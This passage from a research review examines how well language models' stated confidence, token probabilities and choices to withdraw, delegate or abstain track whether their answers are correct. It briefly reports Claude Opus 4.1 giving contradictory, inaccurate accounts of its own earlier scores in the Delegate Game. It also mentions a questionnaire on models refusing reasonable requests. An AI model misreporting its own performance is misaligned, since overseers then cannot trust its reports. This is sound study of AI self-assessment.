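| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second. The drop seems to come from the second task being harder rather than from a loss of insight, because GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

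A model can have a respectable M-ratio and still give ratings that are little help in deciding which answers to check. On the missing-word task, Mistral had an M-ratio of 0.69 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. With the same meta-d′ and a finely graded rating, the AUROC would be about 0.64. Much of the shortfall probably comes from Mistral using so few of the five ratings, since the models used all five only on the first task.

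The tasks don't meet every condition, because their difficulty isn't constant. Some sentences are obviously from a book, and others could come from anywhere. On the first task, DeepSeek and Mistral were wrong more than half the time when they gave the lowest rating. Since the task has only two choices, they would have done better on those trials by giving the other answer. Servajean and Servajean attribute this to where the models' cut-offs happened to fall, and it affected fewer than 2% of trials.

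They also tested whether models adjust their answers to risk. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, models generally gave it less often, and GPT-5 did so on all three tasks. In 23 of 27 comparisons between prompts, $d'$ showed no clear change. It would have fallen if the models had avoided the risky answer at random, so they must mostly have changed their answers in doubtful cases. This is a sensible use of uncertainty, but it doesn't require a model to reflect on its own judgment, because moving the cut-off for giving the risky answer is enough to produce it.

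### A ratio of confidence to confidence

Dai and Wang reported M-ratios in their experiments with confidence scales, although none of their question sets has two classes of stimulus. The paper defines both $d'$ and meta-d′ as the difference in $z$-scores between the shares of right and wrong answers that received high confidence, with a different cut-off for "high" in each. The ratio therefore compares confidence at one cut-off with confidence at another, rather than with the ability to answer the questions.

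| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives the $d'$ used to calculate the ratio. This $d'$ is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. The M-ratio is therefore roughly half of meta-d′ for every model, and dividing by $d'$ barely adjusts for their differences in accuracy. So it isn't surprising that the M-ratio and the AUROC rank the models in the same order.

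The ranking by accuracy differs somewhat from the rankings by the other three measures. Gemini is third on accuracy but fifth on the others, while Maverick is fourth on accuracy and second on the others. GPT-5.2 is first and Qwen3-30B is last on all four measures. Gemini's position is doubtful because its reported AUROC is impossible.

### Measuring information instead

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) dropped the M-ratio, which is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, for open-ended questions. An earlier version had treated right and wrong answers as the two classes. Both measures then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio towards 1 regardless of the model.

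The replacement measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ (no longer the hit rate) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. For someone who gets 70% of answers right and reports high confidence for 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, it is about 0.09. This measure doesn't require bell curves or a second class of stimulus, but it provides no ideal observer to compare the respondent with.

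Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released by 2024 and now mostly of historical interest. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 224,000 trials across the four models. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the models never had to state their confidence as a number.

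| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative. Earlier versions of the paper reported that ranking the models by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli withdrew that result after finding that the grading program often rejected right answers that appeared inside a longer sentence. The program missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative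 to the third most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence is is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions.

Even the corrected rankings are provisional. When people checked a sample of answers from seven models, they judged that 18% of those the new program still rejected were right. Small errors can have a large effect. In one of Rahnev's data sets, changing confidence ratings by one point on 2% of trials lowered people's meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

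Cacioli also measured how much each model's accuracy rose when it kept only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. The gain was 26 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3, 24 for the chat version and 17 for Gemma, the same order as the information scores. But Gemma could have gained at most 37 points, even if its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, compared with 48 for the base version of Llama 3. As a share of the possible gain, the chat version of Llama 3 did best, at 59%, and Gemma still did worst, at 47%.

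### Compressing the model

Cacioli ran quantised models, which store their internal numbers less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Cacioli argues that quantisation shouldn't affect these measures much, because they depend on how the answers rank by confidence, and quantisation preserves that ranking.

Compressing a model doesn't seem to change how its subject areas rank by AUROC. When a compressed and a 16-bit version of Llama 3 8B answered the same 3,000 questions, four subject areas ranked in the same order for both. When the areas were ranked by M-ratio instead, the correlation between the two versions' rankings was zero. Arts and literature went from the lowest ratio, 0.61, to the highest, 1.54, while geography fell from 1.21 to 0.80.

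These results are more likely to come from a fault in the measure than from a real change in the model. Taken literally, they mean that changing how the computer stored the model's numbers greatly increased its insight into literature and reduced its insight into geography. The questions were open-ended, so the ratio had the problem that Cacioli later identified. Some values of $d'$ were also below 0.5, where dividing by $d'$ becomes unstable. The comparison covers one small model, so it can't show how compression affects others.

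### What a gap between confidence and accuracy can mean

People's metacognitive efficiency varies separately from their performance. Cacioli points out that the models' results resemble this, but explicitly limits the comparison to function, not mechanism. Servajean and Servajean likewise make no claim about whether models really monitor themselves. Other researchers use the word "metacognition" less carefully. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition in models, and some papers use the term for simply revising an answer.

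A high M-ratio isn't evidence of a separate monitoring ability. The ideal observer in signal detection theory chooses her answer by which side of the cut-off $x$ falls on and her confidence rating by how far $x$ is from the cut-off, so she needs no second faculty to inspect the first. A low ratio is ambiguous too. Fleming and Lau note that it could come from extra noise in the evidence behind the rating or from cut-offs that drift between trials.

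DeepSeek and Mistral showed the clearest difference that accuracy can't explain. On the positive-or-negative task, their $d'$ was almost identical, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.69 and Mistral's was 0.90. Mistral's ratings evidently preserved more of the evidence behind its answers. This could reflect better monitoring, or just training that left Mistral better at using a five-point scale. Comparing the ratings with token probabilities would help locate the loss. If DeepSeek's token probabilities separated its right and wrong answers as well as Mistral's did, the evidence was probably lost in producing the rating.

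Fleming and Lau point out that weak performers should give less informative confidence ratings even if they use all the evidence they have, because they have less of it. Kruger and Dunning's explanation of the Dunning-Kruger effect requires weak performers to have a lower M-ratio as well. Across Servajean and Servajean's three tasks, Mistral's M-ratio was lower where its $d'$ was lower, as the explanation predicts, but GPT-5's and DeepSeek's M-ratios showed no such pattern.

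Cacioli's results by subject suggest that the questions matter as well. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Three companies made the models, so the cause is more likely to be the science questions, or how the program graded them, than a weakness all four models share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that how well confidence separates right from wrong depends on the task and subject.

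As Cacioli increased the randomness in the models' word choice, accuracy fell, but for three of the four models, confidence remained about equally informative about which answers were right. Token probability can track these errors without any monitoring, because when the software happens to pick an improbable word, the answer's average probability falls and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The result can therefore look like monitoring that survives a drop in performance.

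Mixing easy and hard questions can create an even more misleading result. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, and a quiz contains equal numbers of each. If the model reports the same high confidence on every easy question and the same low confidence on every hard one, its AUROC is about 0.80, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among the hard questions. The score reflects only the model's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, which a teacher could do without seeing its answers.

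Psychologists can hold difficulty constant and rely on the noise in people's judgments to produce both right and wrong answers. Dai and Wang turned randomness off, so any variation in a model's confidence had to come from differences between questions. That variation could still reflect self-knowledge, since a question can be hard for one model and easy for another, but the comparison of 20 models in the previous section showed hardly any sign of it.

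## Screening out uninformative confidence reports

A model that writes 95% after nearly every answer is like a person who ticks "true" all the way down a questionnaire. Clinical personality tests include checks for such habits, and psychologists don't interpret the rest of the results if a person fails them. In April 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli, who also ran the four-model study of token probability in the previous section, proposed in *Before You Interpret the Profile* that researchers screen language models the same way. By November, Cacioli had withdrawn several of the paper's main results because the software had recorded or graded some answers wrongly.

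### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires guard against habitual agreement by including reverse-keyed items. A test of neuroticism might contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit more than responding to what the statements say.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now obsolete, often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. On a five-point scale, they compared each respondent's trait score on ordinary items with the score on reverse-keyed ones. The average difference was close to zero among about a million people, but 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. In a second experiment, they gave the models a hundred different personas and another questionnaire.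 The models' answers didn't vary along five fairly separate dimensions, such as extraversion and neuroticism, as people's answers do. That structure fit the models' answers too poorly for the researchers to begin the usual statistical comparison for measurement invariance.

A widely quotable figure, that response style explains 81% to 90% of the variation in models and 9% to 16% in people, comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already taken. They assumed that respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

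$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait therefore moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation, across respondents, between average answers to ordinary items and average answers to reverse-keyed ones, the share due to bias is

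$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

$\rho$ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the quoted percentages.

The percentages are shares of the stable differences between respondents, so they exclude noise. A high share doesn't mean the bias is large, because even a small bias would produce one if the models hardly differed in personality. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but the share would still be about 78% to 87% without them.

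Most of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on two of the five traits and roughly double on another two. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an October study with newer models, found that the median generative model was shifted by 0.21 human standard deviations on an index of habitual agreement. Every model still distinguished ordinary from reverse-keyed statements less sharply than people did.

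Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias went both ways, with some models tending to disagree. Training models to please users might explain a tendency to agree with everything, but it doesn't obviously explain a tendency to disagree.

### Why high internal consistency can hide the problem

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is high when the items rank respondents in much the same way. A response habit can produce a high alpha as easily as a trait can.

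Suppose two models take a ten-item test of extraversion with answers from 1 to 5. One model always answers 4 and the other always answers 2. If no items are reverse-keyed, the models score 40 and 20, and the first appears more extraverted on every item. If five items are reverse-keyed, the researchers flip those answers, so that 4 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4. Both models then score 30, and the apparent difference in personality disappears.

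Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern across 29 personality and risk-taking tests. For models, the correlation between a test's share of reverse-keyed items and its internal consistency (alpha) was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Tests with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists normally consider good or excellent, but alphas on balanced tests were close to zero.

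A model that gives the same answer twice may still give uninformative reports. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout repeated its answer to a duplicated personality item about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people, but contradicted itself on opposing items about 21% of the time.

Part of the problem could be that personality tests ask about activities that models don't do, such as going to parties. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote a questionnaire about things models do, such as refusing reasonable requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. About half of the items were reverse-keyed. All five scales had alphas of at least 0.93, but the models' self-descriptions correlated on average only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance,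 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

Overconfidence tests normally have no reverse-keyed items, because every question asks how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers could ask half of the time how likely it is to be wrong. A model that always wrote 95 would then report a 95% chance of being right when asked one way and a 95% chance of being wrong when asked the other. Quizzes also allow a check that personality tests don't, because researchers know the correct answers and can see whether confidence is lower on the mistakes.

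### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Cacioli's screen uses data from twenty models that answered the 524 questions in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026). The questions cover six areas, including learning made-up words, social reasoning and comparing magnitudes. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer systems had overtaken by late 2026.

After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. In one of the six areas, the model also made a choice before answering. It could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and get half credit, or decline and get a quarter.

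*Before You Interpret the Profile* calculates six indices from these choices and names them after scales in the MMPI-3, a clinical personality test.

| Index | Definition | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model kept | Keeping everything |
| K | Share of wrong answers that it bet on | Betting on everything |
| F | Share of answers it withdrew on questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs | Withdrawing everything |
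| Fp | Share of right answers that it withdrew | Withdrawing everything |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones | Choices that point the wrong way, if above zero |
| TRIN | Share of all answers that received the commoner of the two choices, keep or withdraw | A fixed response |

Cacioli originally classed a model as invalid if L was at least 95%, if F or Fp was at least 50%, or if RBS was above zero. The four invalid models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and the very small Gemma 3 1B. The average correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right was −0.20 in these models and 0.18 in the other 16. Cacioli also reported that 12 of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles when their choices before and after answering were compared.

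### DeepSeek-R1's missing answers

The average of −0.20 came almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was −0.80. The other three were all within 0.05 of zero.

A correlation of −0.80 is highly informative. In a follow-up paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), R1's choices had an AUROC of 0.03. Reversing them would have given an AUROC of 0.97, while the best of the other models reached 0.72. R1's choices therefore looked like the most informative in the study, but the screen called R1 invalid, which put them in the same class as choices that carry no information. The obvious suspicion was that R1 had understood the options the wrong way round.

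The real cause was the software, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Screen Before You Interpret*, whose November version replaces both papers. In the area with free-text answers, R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions. The program recorded each refusal as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked it wrong. These refusals made up 71 of the 95 answers that R1 appeared to have kept in total.

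On the other 452 questions, R1 made six mistakes. It withdrew all six, but it also withdrew 95% of its right answers, so its choices were nearly useless for filtering out mistakes. The choices were not inverted, since R1 withdrew wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but it may have misunderstood the options in some other way. It withdrew 37% of its right answers while also betting that they were correct, which is strange if withdrawing is supposed to express doubt.

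The free-text grading had problems with other models too. Cacioli found that 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were right, such as "ln|x| + C" where the answer key had "ln(x)". A separate, stricter check found 73. Cacioli dropped this area from the main analysis. It was also the only area where models made choices before answering, so Cacioli has withdrawn the finding about 12 of the 20 models until someone regrades the answers.

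In the corrected analysis, 15 models are valid and only R1 is invalid. The other four (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 80B Think and GPT-5.4 nano) are indeterminate. Among the valid models, the average correlation between keeping an answer and being correct is now about 0.22.

### A result built into the screen

Several of the indices use correctness, so it isn't surprising that the choices of models that fail the screen don't track correctness. *Before You Interpret the Profile* acknowledges this overlap and offers the correlation across individual questions as an independent test, arguing that this correlation has no algebraic connection to any of the indices.

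But it does. For a model that gets a share $p$ of the questions right and keeps a share $q$ of its answers, the correlation is

$$r = -\text{RBS}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The square root is never negative, so whenever RBS is above zero, the correlation must be below zero. Three of the four models that originally failed had an RBS above zero. Their negative correlations followed from how Cacioli had sorted the models, so they couldn't confirm that the sorting was right.

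The follow-up paper tried to validate the screen by showing that it predicted how much a model's accuracy improves when the model discards its least confident answers. That test used the same answers and the same choices to keep or withdraw them, along with the bets, and Cacioli now describes the comparison as close to circular.

The original rules could also pass a respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random. In Cacioli's later simulations, a slightly revised version of the rules passed such a respondent about half the time. A model now counts as valid only if it withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Random respondents meet this condition in 2% to 4% of simulations. This makes the screen more sensible, but the correlation can no longer be used as evidence for the screen, since a model needs a positive correlation to pass.

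A model can pass the screen even if its withdrawals are a poor guide to its mistakes. Two valid models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, have similar correlations (0.31 and 0.29) but behave very differently. Gemini withdrew three of its 30 wrong answers and none of its right ones, so someone who relied on its withdrawals would miss 90% of its mistakes. Haiku withdrew 28 of its 47 wrong answers, along with 78 right ones.

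The screen also works worst on the most accurate models, because it relies on wrong answers and they give few. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which suggests that it tends to keep every answer, but 24 mistakes are too few to be sure. Under Cacioli's rules, the screen can class a model that keeps every wrong answer as invalid only if it gives at least 35 of them, and a model that keeps 95% only if it gives at least 139. Half of the 20 models gave fewer than 35. Screening stronger models would require harder questions or many more of them.

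### Trained policies and introspection

Cacioli's screen doesn't require introspection, only that a model's choices contain information about which answers are right. Cacioli can therefore accept, and does, a sceptic's possible objection that a model choosing "keep" or "bet" is following a policy it learned in training and isn't reporting on any inner state. A random number generator that produced "keep" 95% of the time would fail the screen for the same reason as a model that did so.

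This is enough to catch mistakes, but not to claim that the model knows what it knows, and Cacioli doesn't make that claim. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that seem difficult, without any self-knowledge. Such a model could easily pass the screen.

The objection is more troublesome when a model fails. As with the absinthe question, each of the 452 questions in the corrected analysis has two options, so a model should never give its own answer less than a 50% chance of being right. It should therefore keep every answer, unless keeping a wrong one is worse than withdrawing a right one. Qwen 80B Think kept all but four of its answers and got 94% right. It may have been unable to identify which answers were doubtful, or it may have been able to identify some but had no reason to withdraw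 them.

Results from another test favor the second possibility. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions, Qwen 80B Think had an AUROC of 0.75, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.77, and even R1, the one invalid model, had 0.77. With a scale, all three could separate their right answers from their wrong ones moderately well. Gemma 3 12B, however, passed the screen but had an AUROC of only 0.51 on MMLU. Across the 20 models, how well their choices tracked correctness on the original questions had almost no correlation with their AUROC on MMLU (−0.07). Both the questions and the response format differed between the tests, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

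Applying the screen to a 0–100 scale also requires a cut-off for high confidence. Models put most of their ratings near the top of the scale, so the results depend heavily on this cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, the screen classed 24 of 33 models as invalid because they almost never gave a lower rating. It classed 28 or 29 of the 33 as valid when the cut-off was between 90 and 95.

### How repeatable the scores are

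Few researchers check whether tests of this kind give repeatable results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 tests of the cultural values of language models and found reliability statistics for only three. There is more evidence on the reliability of metacognition tests, but it isn't very reassuring.

Cacioli's verdicts often changed when the screen used a random half of the questions. Only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. The correction also lowered L's internal consistency across areas, from an alpha of 0.92 to 0.64.

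The AUROC for stated confidence is more repeatable, at least as an overall score. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), 33 models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each, and their AUROCs on one random half of the questions correlated at 0.87 with those on the other half. But each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects was barely repeatable, with a typical correlation of 0.16. This test could therefore give good support to a claim that one model has better-informed confidence than another, but a claim that a particular model is good at judging its law answers and bad at judging its physics answers would probably not hold for a new set of questions.

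The atlas also had a software problem similar to the one with R1. The program filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence rating in a reply from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 questions, and the first version of the paper described the result as an unusual pattern of self-monitoring. Without the filled-in ratings, the model's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80, one of the highest in the study.

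Even a reliable improvement in AUROC can have more than one cause. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently gotten wrong. On questions that only the newer model got wrong, its confidence still averaged 91. Claude Opus 4.5's improvement over Opus 4.1 came only partly from correcting confident mistakes. On the confident mistakes that both models made, average confidence fell from 89 to 81, which looks more like the newer model judging its own answers better.

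Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, set a reliability standard before collecting data from people and found that none of the test's five tasks met it in full. The paper's main result is nevertheless a gap between scores on two of those tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100 on the task that measures whether confidence follows accuracy, but 41 on the task that measures whether confidence varies sensibly with difficulty. On the second task, it gave a confidence of 100 for eleven of the twelve questions and 95 for the other.

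Oliveira takes the 47-point gap as a sign that an overall score can hide overconfidence in some areas. But the tasks had different questions, confidence scales and scoring formulas. A model that always reports the same confidence gets about 50 on the first task but loses 30 points on the second for never varying it. The grader also marked one of Flash's twelve answers wrong because it included a Nobel laureate's middle initial.

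## Evidence from model choices and internal activations

A model's stated confidence can mislead in two ways. It may leave out information the model has about its uncertainty, as when GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals omitted much of the uncertainty in its token probabilities. Or it may have little to do with what the model computed about the question, which may be the case when Gemini 3.1 Pro habitually reports 100. Researchers have therefore studied what models do when they can skip a question, and their internal activations while they answer.

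These experiments can provide evidence that a model has information about whether its answers are correct, that it uses this information, or that it has access to its own state. A model has the information if some signal differs between right and wrong answers, and it uses the information if changing that signal changes what the model does. Access also requires the signal to come from how this particular model is handling the question, rather than from features any reader could see. For example, a quiz contestant who passes on every question with an obscure name in it has information and uses it, but she is relying on the name and would pass on the same questions if she were deciding for a stranger.

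### Handing the question to a teammate

Researchers who study metacognition in animals can't ask for a confidence rating, so they let the animal skip trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or handing it to a teammate. The model first sees 50 similar questions with its own answers, which are not graded, and the teammate's results, which are. This lets it judge how good the teammate is.

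Ackerman had already asked each model all the questions in an ordinary test, so he could check whether it kept the ones it had answered correctly. The 17 models came out between February 2024 and August 2025, and none is close to the best models of late 2026. The newest were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off.

A model could do well at this game by handing over questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For models that reveal token probabilities, he also controlled for each model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

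With these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed a significant correlation on all four question sets, though newer models tended to do better. Correlations were higher, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its token probability over the options. This second measure can show that a model acts on its uncertainty even when that uncertainty poorly predicts whether its answers are correct.

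The practical gains were small. A model that keeps the right questions should help the team beat both its own score and its teammate's. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this, by 5.4 points on GPQA, the expert science questions, and 8.6 points on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's models generally delegated too little. Some models also delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

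Models' explanations of their choices were less reliable than the choices. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote in one reply that it had got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right and in others that it had got 32, although the prompt didn't show which of its answers were correct.

### Question type and response format

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, found that eight of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than chance would explain, but this was true of only two on SimpleQA. One might expect the opposite from people, who often seem to know at a glance whether they know a fact.

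GPQA has multiple-choice reasoning questions and SimpleQA has short-answer factual ones, so either the question type or the response format could have caused the difference. To separate the two, the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once the options were listed, and models did worse on the reasoning questions without options, so the format seemed to matter more than the question type.

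But a gain in accuracy also depends on how readily a model delegates and on whether it changes its answers between the test and the game. Most of the difference between question sets disappeared when the interim report instead correlated each model's choices with whether its earlier answers were correct. Ackerman's final paper, which tested more models, found no significant difference by question type (p = .32) or format (p = .08), though the second p-value is low enough that an effect of format remains possible. Ackerman hadn't yet run the game on people, so the human advantage for facts is a guess.

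### Choosing without introspection

A model could succeed at the Delegate Game without using any sense of confidence. It picks its reply from a single set of probabilities covering the four answer letters and the letter for delegating. If the four answers split the probability so that none of them has much, the letter for delegating can be the most probable reply.

Ackerman tested whether competition between letters explained the effect by having the model first decide only whether to answer, then showing it the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was weaker but generally still present among models that had done well in the main game, so competition between letters does not fully explain it. Unlisted cues still could, as could a model having learned in training which subjects it is bad at. The game is good evidence that models have and use some information about their likely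 mistakes, but weaker evidence that they get it by monitoring themselves.

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was, and must give a different one. In a control version, it is told only that the answer was lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half the change that perfect self-knowledge would produce. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all of Ackerman's checks meant to rule out other strategies on both multiple-choice sets.

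This looks more like access to the model's own state, but an outsider could use a similar strategy. Anyone who hears that a stranger got a question wrong can guess that the stranger gave the obvious wrong answer and pick a different one. Telling the model that another model's answer was wrong would help separate the two explanations.

### Abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use their confidence. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the token probability of each model's answer, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

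The last two columns of the table show how well token probability and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in the original test.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Share abstained | Accuracy on questions answered | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
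| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.63 | 0.53 |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. The accuracies in the fourth column are calculated from the paper's percentages of right, wrong and withheld answers. The paper's text reports higher accuracies for Qwen (73.1%) and Gemma (60.5%), which don't match those percentages. It also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, apparently on the questions used for rescaling, but 0.75 on the main set.

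A 10-point increase in GPT-4o's confidence, measured earlier by token probability, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. To rule out surface difficulty as the explanation, the researchers compared confidence with three other predictors: how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of them.

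The 20-run score is a strong control because it reflects whatever makes a question hard for GPT-4o in particular. The summary of wording and topic is a weaker control because it kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation. Confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.106.

A model can use a confidence signal to decide when to abstain even if that signal is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, and its accuracy on the rest rose by only about five points. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, though it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models evaluate their answers separately from forming a preference among the options.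 A shared cue, such as an unfamiliar name, could also affect both the confidence a model states and whether it abstains.

### Turning confidence up and down

A correlation between confidence and abstention can't show which causes which, so the researchers also changed Gemma's internal activity directly, using a technique called activation steering. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. The researchers subtracted one group's average activity from the other's to get a direction, then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activity on 500 new questions.

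Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. An effect this large leaves little doubt that the steering direction influences abstention. It is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The researchers built it from differences in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so it could simply be a direction for abstaining.

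They argue against this with a statistical analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma acts on its confidence. But Gemma always gave the reply with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. Their measure of shifted confidence is the change in the gap between these probabilities. Steering could hardly have changed how often Gemma abstained without changing that gap, so the 67% isn't independent evidence. A cleaner test would steer Gemma when it can't abstain and check whether its stated confidence changes too.

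In the last experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if they were less than a certain percentage sure, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but models didn't apply them literally. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have abstained only when the threshold was above 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. At the same confidence, Gemma abstained half the time at a threshold of 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%.

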